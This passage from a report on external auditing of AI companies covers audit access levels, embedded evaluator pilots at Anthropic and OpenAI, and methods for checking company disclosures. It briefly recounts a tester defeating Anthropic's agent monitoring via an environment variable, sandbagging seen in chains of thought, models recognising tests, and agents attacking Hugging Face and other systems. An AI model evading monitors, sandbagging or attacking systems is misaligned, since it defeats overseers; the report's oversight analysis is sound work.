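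Queries also reveal little about rare failures. If a reviewer sends 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million similar conversations would include about 10,000 failures. Random prompts would almost certainly miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular phrase appears.

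### Deeper access to the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is a major source of the argument that reviewers need more than queries. The paper calls query-only access black-box, full access to the model's inner workings white-box, and anything in between grey-box. It calls access to documents, code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access.

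Casper and colleagues criticize black-box audits for several reasons. The results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of. A company that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and when they find a problem, they learn little about how to fix it. Yet as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading private models had been black-box, with little information beyond summaries such as model cards.

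Companies have since given some evaluators versions of their models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biological risks tried it with and without safeguards. If the public product doesn't explain how to grow a virus, the model may lack the information, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer. Evaluators can tell which by testing the version without safeguards. If the Oversight Board could have sent its prompts to the same models without their filters, it would have known which refusals came from the models.

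Even a tester who has the model both with and without its safeguards cannot tell whether the safeguards are running everywhere. In early 2026, a tester at Anthropic could have correctly found that Claude was dangerous without its biological-weapons filter and that the filter worked well, even though the filter was off on the contractor platforms.

The 2024 paper, which came out before models that reason at length became common, has no separate category for the chain of thought. The chain of thought is text, like any other output, but a company can hide it. OpenAI gave several testers direct access to it and says this helped them identify cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the board's study, the reasoning might have shown whether a model considered the law, the user's safety or the possibility that it was being tested. That would have been a clue to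 the cause but not proof of it, as Google's misplaced penalty illustrates.

With access to the weights, a reviewer can examine the calculations inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and see whether the answers differ. With the weights, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander, since that activity does not seem to reflect the user's politics.

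A reviewer with this access can also calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. This test matters most if somebody might steal the weights or the company plans to publish them. Comparing checkpoints could show when in training a model began to treat protests against some governments differently.

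Reviewers can do all of this without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the reviewer runs tests on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. In their comparison, this allows every white-box technique except copying. Another proposal is for reviewers to develop their tests on a mock model and for the company to then run them on the real one. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open problem in 2024.

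Some companies publish their models' weights, so reviewers can study those models without asking for access. METR lists 15 evaluations of models since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release weights openly. An outsider can examine a DeepSeek model more thoroughly than most evaluators can examine ChatGPT and still know very little about how DeepSeek made its decisions.

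### Documents, training data and internal systems

The Oversight Board could have learned only from the company's own files whether a government had asked for restrictions. Casper and colleagues argue that documents let auditors trace a problem to a decision and see how the developer responded to its own test results. Knowing which tests the company has already run also helps auditors avoid repeating them.

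Training data can explain model behaviour that puzzles outsiders, but companies publish very little about it. For its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partner organisations and its users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data. Researchers who could inspect widely used public datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

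Using a system can reveal flaws that documents about it do not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) describes a test from March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made the monitoring system misclassify agents' activity and become much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A description of the monitoring would not have revealed the flaw, because Anthropic did not know about it.

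### What has changed since 2024

Testing a finished model through queries is probably less informative now than when Casper and colleagues criticised it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no such test could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model.

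Models also recognise tests more often now. Apollo Research found that this complicated the results of its earlier work with OpenAI. A reviewer can partly avoid the problem by reading the company's internal records of models doing real work for its staff, because those models had less reason to suspect a test.

Access has improved too, but unevenly. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that most outside evaluators of leading models still tested them through an interface, without seeing the developer's live systems. Companies have become more willing to share documents, transcripts and conversations with staff. Outside research on the inner workings of private models still seems rare.

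METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further than most earlier reviews. For an exercise that ran from February to March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information and to models they were using internally. This let METR examine four competitors during the same period. METR also sent the companies a questionnaire.

A questionnaire is an easy way to ask several companies the same things, and a refusal to answer is informative if the others have answered. But the companies write the answers, and they can report only what they know. The environment variable at Anthropic shows how much a questionnaire can miss. If METR had asked whether Anthropic monitored its internal agents, Anthropic could have honestly said yes. But one person with three weeks of access found that an agent might be able to get around the monitoring. METR had no comparable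 stay inside the other three companies that spring, so similar flaws there could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Access equal to that of staff

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies proposed that reviewers should see about as much as the company's employees do, which is a different standard of equality from Nossel's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which says the evaluators should verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these two commitments from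 the general support expressed by Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have access equal to that of a company's "own highly privileged employees". They would get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and could talk to staff in private. Some signatories lead or work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they have an interest in the outcome but also know from experience what evaluators lack.

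For decisions about models, employee-level access is a much more demanding standard than the access Meta gives its Oversight Board. The board receives answers to its questions, while an evaluator with employee-level access can look things up and notice what nobody thought to ask about. The evaluator's access also improves whenever employees' access does, without further negotiation. For example, if the company builds a better tool for searching its agents' transcripts, the evaluator gets it too.

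It works less well for decisions about users. The letter makes an exception for customers' sensitive data, so an evaluator with everything else the letter requests might still be unable to read the conversations that led to Belo's closure. A senior risk assessor may not have access to them either. For account closures, the reviewer should see whatever the employees who decide appeals see, once the user has agreed.

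Employees' knowledge also has limits. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR reported that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about much of the evidence. Giving a reviewer the same access as staff cannot supply an explanation that the staff don't have.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and is too close socially to the staff of AI companies. The point about authority is correct, so the reviewer should ask the company to commit publicly to access for a fixed period. The lack of authority is not a reason to refuse access, since METR has found real flaws without any power over Anthropic.

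### What Anthropic has provided

Anthropic began to deliver on its pledge a month later. It reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Its stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

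The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members of the METR team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work.

Earlier reviews of Anthropic show how much access can differ even within one company. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new access. For the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive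 other non-public data.

A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the facts it gives. That is worth doing, because an argument can fail even if its facts are right. But the reviewer has to take the facts on trust and cannot tell what Anthropic left out. With the underlying data, METR could form its own view of whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. Anyone who reads that METR "reviewed" a risk report should check what information METR had.

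### What OpenAI has provided

Before its November programme, OpenAI had hosted METR and Redwood Research for six days for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues note that the reviewers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The reviewers also had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More time might have helped them as much as more access.

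On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of most of them. Two of the assessors have set out their own terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire, the newcomer among the four, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

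| Assessor | Duration | Models | Records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Training data, test results, changes made during training, behaviour that monitors flagged | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | A first phase on one training run, with a test of monitoring to follow | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records for that run | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
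| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful, including at least one internal model, with raw chains of thought | Selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Ongoing collaboration | The inner workings of models | Material from training runs | Monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

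This is far more than a reviewer could learn from ChatGPT. METR can sample checkpoints from a very large training run and choose its own priorities within it. Apollo can compare what happened in training with what happened when staff used the models. Together, they cover several of the records AISI lacked when it tried to explain Mythos 5.

This access is also less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that none of the assessors could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Access to staff is limited too. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which companies promised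 to work with outside evaluators or auditors, and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both statements are reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce already plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. But the Evaluator Forum had published a fairly specific definition two months earlier, so OpenAI could have said which parts of it the pilots meet. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that early habits in auditing tend to persist. If other companies copy these pilots, "embedded" may mean much less than it did in September.

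Goodfire's work, unlike that of the other three, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but anyone judging whether oversight of OpenAI is adequate should probably count three outside reviewers instead of four.

### Narrow access or a general pass

The pilots reflect a disagreement about how to decide what an evaluator needs. OpenAI prefers to begin with a safety claim, a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, the structured arguments that combine such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also designs evaluations around verifying or disproving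 developers' claims. Apollo's pilot tests four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls.

Starting from a claim makes it easier to justify each request and to know when the work is done. But the developer normally writes the claims, and it will not write one about a gap it has not noticed, such as the missing filter on contractor traffic. An evaluator who could look around more freely might notice such a gap.

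Charnock and colleagues suggest a good compromise. An evaluator would start with the access that comparable staff have and could request more. The developer would have to grant each request or share a specific reason for refusing. In Transluce's pilot, by contrast, OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can see whether the narrow scope did much harm.

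The company has reason to worry about broad access. An evaluator who sits in the office may overhear plans unrelated to safety that would be valuable to a competitor. But other industries deal with this routinely. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. An AI company could do the same, and could also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, a restriction its own employees may not face.

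### Matching access to the question

A workable rule is for reviewers to write down the finding the review must be able to support, list the other explanations that could produce the same evidence, and ask for the least access that would distinguish the finding from those explanations. If no access on offer would do that, they should narrow the finding.

The Oversight Board's study follows this rule if its finding is that ten models treat criticism of different governments differently. The public products were enough to show that, and access to the weights would have added burden without making the finding more certain. To claim that companies had given in to governments, the board would need the companies' correspondence with those governments and the instructions to graders. It would need the weights only if those files contained no evidence and training seemed to be the cause.

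There are good reasons to prefer less access where it is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which was always a little optimistic and is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests. The other advantages remain. Anyone can also check the results for a public product by repeating the test, which isn't possible with secret evidence.

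Deep access also takes up reviewers' time, which is scarce. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took roughly six and a half, and the stay that exposed the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring took less than one. Few organisations can do this work, so a team that spends months inside one company is not examining the others. A short visit with a precise target can be more useful than a long, vaguely defined one.

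Sometimes reviewers should examine the company's tests rather than repeat them. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to their comments. This kind of review works when the main doubt is about the method, but it would not be enough if the doubt were about whether OpenAI had reported its results honestly.

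If reviewers ask for too little access, people may read more into the review than it can support. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can increase trust in a system without good reason. Reviewers can reduce this risk by stating what access they had in the same sentence as the finding. For example, "We found no sabotage in 2,000 conversations with the public product" is a modest and useful result. If the reviewers write only "we found no sabotage", readers may think they also looked at how the company uses the model internally.

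The agreement should let the reviewer get deeper access when a specific finding calls for it, because the first results may raise new questions. For Belo's closure, a reviewer could start with the decision record, the conversations that triggered the closure and the rule Anthropic applied. If the record showed that an employee had misread the rule, the reviewer could stop there. If it showed that a language model had judged the account, the reviewer would next ask for that model's instructions and the chance to rerun the case, and would need checkpoints only if the instructions were sound.

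## Checking that the company's answers are true and complete

In May 2021, the Oversight Board ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. It had learned far less about cross-check, the company's separate review system for prominent users, than the Wall Street Journal revealed that September. The Journal published internal documents about the system that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had given it.

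Facebook had answered most of the board's questions in that case, so a high response rate doesn't show that a reviewer knows what matters. Reviewers need ways to check whether the company's answers are true and complete.

### What Facebook told the board about cross-check

When software or a moderator finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Facebook normally removes it. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while other staff reviewed it. According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company built the system to prevent over-enforcement, such as removing posts that break no rule.

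In the Trump case, the Oversight Board asked Facebook whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook replied that some "high profile" accounts got an additional internal review to reduce errors, and linked to an article it had published in 2018. The board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021* describe this answer as consistent with the article, but conclude that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

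Much of the missing information came out over the next year, first in the newspaper and then in Meta's answers to questions for the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022.

| Subject | What Facebook first told the board | What the board learned later |
|---|---|---|
| How cross-check treats a post | Staff give it an additional review | Some flagged posts never got the review and stayed up |
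| How often cross-check makes mistakes | It could not compare error rates for a "small number of decisions" | The lists held at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to the newspaper |
| Who is on the lists | A brief public explanation about "high-visibility content" | Selection depended partly on how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake |
| Whether some accounts are exempt from the rules | No | Software made about 1,000 automatic exceptions a day |

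Facebook later admitted that it should not have written "small number". It explained that cross-check seems small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day, but recognised that the phrase could mislead. It put the average at under 10,000 reviews a day, which could still come to more than three million a year. The board had never directly asked how big the system was. Reviewers should ask for a figure when a company describes the size of something only in words.

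Facebook's denial that it exempted accounts from its rules is harder to explain. In a September 2021 briefing, it told the Oversight Board that one set of rules applied to everyone. Meta later disclosed what it calls technical corrections, which automatically block a particular penalty for a particular account. It acknowledged that different teams had added these separately, so some accounts had "inadvertently" escaped many penalties. Facebook may have described its policy honestly in 2021, but it did not accurately describe what its software had been doing. Reviewers should therefore ask what a system has done recently as well as what the rule is.

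The opinion also established that the extra review took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts by users in the United States. One post waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views soon after they appear, so a late removal often achieves little. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, users reportedly viewed the video 56 million times before Facebook removed it, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

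Even in 2022, the board did not get the full list of accounts that were guaranteed the extra review, though it asked repeatedly. Meta refused on privacy grounds, although the board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed more. After almost five months, Meta supplied a version without names that showed little beyond each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta classed it as "civic" or "partner". For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, even those details were missing or uninformative. The board could not tell whether a country's journalists had the same protection as its politicians.

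### True answers can still be incomplete

An answer is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the reviewer's conclusion. The two need different tests, because a company can pass a very strict test of accuracy while hiding most of what matters. Facebook's reply about Trump's account, for example, seems to have been broadly accurate but was badly incomplete.

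A company can also answer a reviewer's question with an accurate number that measures something else. Meta's Oversight Board wanted to know whether cross-check, the company's extra review of some posts, led to more accurate decisions than ordinary moderation. Meta gave it the overturn rate, the share of posts that the extra review found acceptable after all, which ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. This rate shows how often the later reviewers disagreed with the original decision, but not who was right. To find out, experts would have to judge a sample of the posts without seeing either decision.

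Sometimes a company has no answer because it never did the analysis. The board asked whether users on the lists received lighter penalties, and Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and had found no research on the subject. The board could not tell whether Meta had never tracked this or was withholding the results. A reviewer can then ask which fields the company's databases contain. If one table records who was on a list and another records each penalty, someone can calculate the missing figure.

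### Testing accuracy with a sample

Suppose an AI company gives a reviewer a list of 100,000 account closures and claims that an employee read each case. The reviewer can't check them all, but can check a random sample. If 2% of the records are wrong, the chance that 149 randomly chosen records are all right is 0.98^149, or about 0.049. So a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong record.

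The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the list, so 149 records would also be enough for a list of ten million closures. Rarer errors need larger samples: 299 records if 1% of the entries are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

If the reviewer finds no errors in 149 records, the error rate is probably below 2%, but a 2% error rate across Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would mean 228,000 false records. If the reviewer finds one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. It would then make sense to enlarge the sample and find out what caused the error.

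The calculation works only if the reviewer draws the sample properly. The company should hand over a fixed copy of the list before it knows which records the reviewer will choose, and the reviewer should choose them using its own random numbers. Otherwise staff could correct the awkward records first. The company may also treat a case differently once it knows the case is under review. The Oversight Board discovered that Facebook added users to cross-check after the board had selected their appeals, so what Facebook did to their accounts afterwards did not show how it treated other people.

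Reviewers also need to compare each sampled record with evidence from a different source. For a closed account, this could be the log of what the employee opened on screen or the notice the user received. A second report from the same database will match the record even if the database is wrong.

A reviewer who samples from the company's list cannot find a record that is missing from it, however large the sample. If a company made 1,000 decisions and listed only 900, the reviewer could check all 900, find every one correct and still know nothing about the other 100. Anthropic's first search for incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems had this weakness. It missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so checking the original transcripts again, even perfectly, would not have found that incident.

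### Testing completeness with another list

To find missing records, a reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on the company's list. Suppose a company lists 800 safety incidents from the past year, and the reviewer has separately collected 50 from users, security researchers and other companies. The reviewer finds 40 of these 50 on the company's list.

Suppose a company lists 800 incidents, including 40 of the 50 that the reviewer knows about. If those 50 are typical, the company has listed about 80% of all incidents, and the true total is 800 divided by 0.8, or about 1,000. About 200 incidents are therefore missing from the list, although the reviewer can name only ten of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

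Fifty incidents is a small number, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true total could be anywhere between about 900 and 1,200. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, severe incidents tend to be on both.

For example, suppose there were 1,500 incidents, 500 severe and 1,000 minor. The company listed all the severe ones and 300 of the minor ones, for a total of 800. The reviewer heard mostly about severe incidents, and knows of 36 severe and 14 minor ones. The company's list will include all 36 severe incidents and about four of the minor ones. That is again 40 out of 50, so the reviewer will again estimate 1,000 incidents, although there were 1,500.

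The reviewer can reduce this error by doing the calculation separately for each group. This gives a total of 500 for the severe incidents and, from 4 out of 14, about 1,050 for the minor ones. The second total is close to the truth, though with only 14 incidents this is partly luck. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewer collects incidents mainly from people who complain that the company ignored them, because few of those incidents will be on the company's list. The method cannot count incidents that nobody noticed, because neither list will contain them.

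People and organisations that received something from the company, or were harmed by its actions, are good sources for a second list. NCMEC knows how many reports of child abuse material it received from Anthropic. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack by OpenAI's agents. A reviewer of account bans could invite banned users to write in directly. Complaints that come through the company's own appeals system make a worse list, because the company decides what gets through. As of mid-2022, around a third of the content in Meta's cross-check programme could not reach the Oversight Board on appeal, so the board's caseload could not have shown how Meta treated that content.

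A leak can also give reviewers a second list of documents to check the company's disclosures against. When Facebook asked the board for its opinion, it wrote that it expected to share the documents Haugen had given the newspaper, except those covered by attorney-client privilege. The board could then compare what the company handed over with what it knew to exist, which it usually could not do. But a review should not depend on an employee being willing to leak documents.

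### How financial auditors do it

Financial auditors have long tested accuracy and completeness by tracing records in opposite directions. To check that recorded sales are real, an auditor picks sales from the accounts and looks for the delivery notes. To check that all sales were recorded, the auditor starts with delivery notes from the warehouse and looks for the matching sales in the accounts.

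An auditor looking for unrecorded debts may check payments made in the weeks after the year ends, since some will be for bills the company should already have recorded. The auditor may also write to suppliers, including those the company claims it owes nothing.

The same approach suits AI companies. A reviewer can pick accounts at random from the servers' record of those that stopped working, rather than from the list of bans, and ask for the decision record of each. If the company numbers its incident reports in order, the reviewer can also look for gaps. A gap may only mean that somebody deleted a duplicate, but the company should be able to show that.

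Totals can also reveal omissions. Suppose a company had 10 million accounts in January, opened 2 million during the year and had 11 million in December, so it must have lost 1 million. If its lists of bans and voluntary closures add up to 900,000, then 100,000 closures are unexplained. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't require reading anybody's conversations. The totals should come from a different system from the lists, such as billing, or the same fault may affect both.

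Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against records held by its banks, customers and suppliers. But many of an AI company's decisions affect nobody outside it, at least at first. If a team quietly switches off a monitor on an internal model, there may be no record of it outside the company. A reviewer then has to rely on automatic logs that the team could not edit, and on people who were there.

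### Asking the staff

Employees are often the only people who know that a document exists or that an official answer leaves something out. A reviewer should be able to choose whom to interview, and to talk to them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Asking several people the same factual question separately helps. If the company's written answer names two kinds of automatic exception and an engineer can think of four, the reviewer knows what to ask for next. The most useful question may be to ask employees what the reviewer has forgotten to ask about.

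Some employees will not speak in an interview that their manager knows about. They need a way to contact the reviewer directly, and a written promise that the company will not punish them or try to identify them. This protection is weak when only a few people could have known what the employee reported. The reviewer can help by asking the company for a broad set of records that includes the important one, so the request does not reveal who spoke.

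Interviews can mislead reviewers because people forget, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, and an engineer may know one system well and misunderstand the rest. Internal messages are useful because staff wrote them before the review began. One of the internal cross-check documents that the Wall Street Journal published described some of the practices as "not publicly defensible", which nobody would have put in an official answer to the board. Messages also contain much private and irrelevant material, so a reviewer could agree to have access only to the channels where staff discuss the systems under review, and to have every search logged.

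OpenAI's pilots with outside assessors allow much less than this. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR that assessors lacked access to Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She argued that employees help evaluators see what they are missing. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

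OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. OpenAI's description of the programme, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs.

This arrangement is probably adequate for questions about how a monitor works, since the engineers who built it are likely to be on the list, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions. An employee who thinks the company has misled Apollo couldn't talk to Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation from the start, so many would keep quiet. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but it could require Apollo's staff to sign confidentiality agreements without controlling who talks to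 them.

### When a reviewer can publish what an employee said

Apollo has also agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in March. Apollo could ask for the monitoring records from those weeks. If they are blank, Apollo has proof without needing OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential details from the report. If Apollo has no access to the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the fact in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it could not settle the point.

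There is a good case for the rule. The engineer may have confused a monitor being off with a dashboard being broken, and a false accusation would damage both OpenAI and Apollo. An attestation also turns a casual remark into a statement the company is responsible for. But the rule gives OpenAI considerable control over facts that exist only in its employees' memories, including most of the reasons for its decisions. When OpenAI declines an attestation, readers who learn of it will not know whether the claim was false, secret or merely embarrassing. A better rule would require the company to confirm the fact, deny it in writing or give a specific reason for doing neither.

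Signed attestations can also help with completeness. Financial auditors normally obtain a letter in which managers state that they have disclosed everything relevant. Auditors still run their own tests, since the managers may be lying or mistaken. A reviewer of an AI company could ask a named executive to sign a statement that a list includes every incident of a certain type between two dates. The statement would also describe which systems staff searched and which they did not. If Facebook had needed someone to sign for its claim about a "small number of decisions", that person would probably have checked how many there were.

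### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' willingness to talk depends on how others who talked were treated. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

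Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove that access. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and warned that the dismissals were discouraging others from speaking up.

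OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company accused the three of a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the specific reasons for the dismissals, and it did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

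Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot describe without exposing private or confidential information. Korbak may also have broken a rule about how to share material with METR while doing what he reasonably understood to be his job. Fairly ordinary evidence would help: the instructions Korbak had about METR, the messages he sent, and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI could show these to an independent person without publishing them.

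An OpenAI engineer who hears Korbak's account but no specific alternative has a reason to be careful with METR, even if that account is wrong. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which is one of the four assessors it announced in November. The assessors have less access than Sam Altman promised in September, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

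A review agreement should require the company to write down in advance what its staff may share with the reviewer, so that employees don't have to guess. It should also give the reviewer at least two contacts inside the company, and prompt notice if one of them is removed. If the company wants to dismiss somebody who has recently helped the reviewer, it should first show its reasons to an independent person whom both sides accept. The company could still dismiss an employee who had leaked secrets, and the remaining staff would have some reason to believe its explanation.

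## Agreeing what may be withheld and what may be published

A company can withhold information by refusing to show it to the reviewer, or by showing it and forbidding the reviewer to publish it. Forbidding publication does much less damage to a review. For example, Meta's Oversight Board could not publish how many decisions relied on the bank entry for the police cartoon, but it could still use the number to judge how serious the mistake was. It could not use the names on the cross-check lists in its review, because Meta never showed them to the Board.

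Most reasons for secrecy are reasons to keep information from competitors, criminals or the general public. They apply much less to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, so a company should have to justify withholding information from reviewers separately from withholding it from the public.

### The reasons for withholding

Users' privacy is probably the best reason to keep a reviewer away from raw material. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and they never agreed to let an outsider read their conversations. Removing names often fails to protect them. If a conversation mentions a rare disease, a small town and an employer, a neighbour could work out who wrote it.

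When a user has complained, the reviewer can ask them for permission to read the conversation. Asking every user is impractical for a sample of thousands of conversations, but the reviewer can read these on the company's premises, with names removed and without taking copies, and publish only totals. Meta could have handled the cross-check lists similarly, by letting the board's staff read the names in a Meta office, count the journalists and politicians in each country, and publish the counts. Privacy is no reason to withhold the parts of a decision record that reveal nothing about the user, such as how long an employee spent on the case.

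Security is a good reason to delay publication. METR found that an environment variable confused Anthropic's monitoring. If it had published the variable's name that day, an intruder or an AI agent that read the report online could have exploited the flaw. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not the maker has fixed it. Reviews of AI companies need a similar deadline. Without one, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

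Some information never becomes safe to publish, such as the steps a model gave someone for designing a pathogen. In such cases, the reviewer can publish the result, for example that the model gave usable instructions in 7 of 50 attempts, and share the transcripts only with a trusted body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

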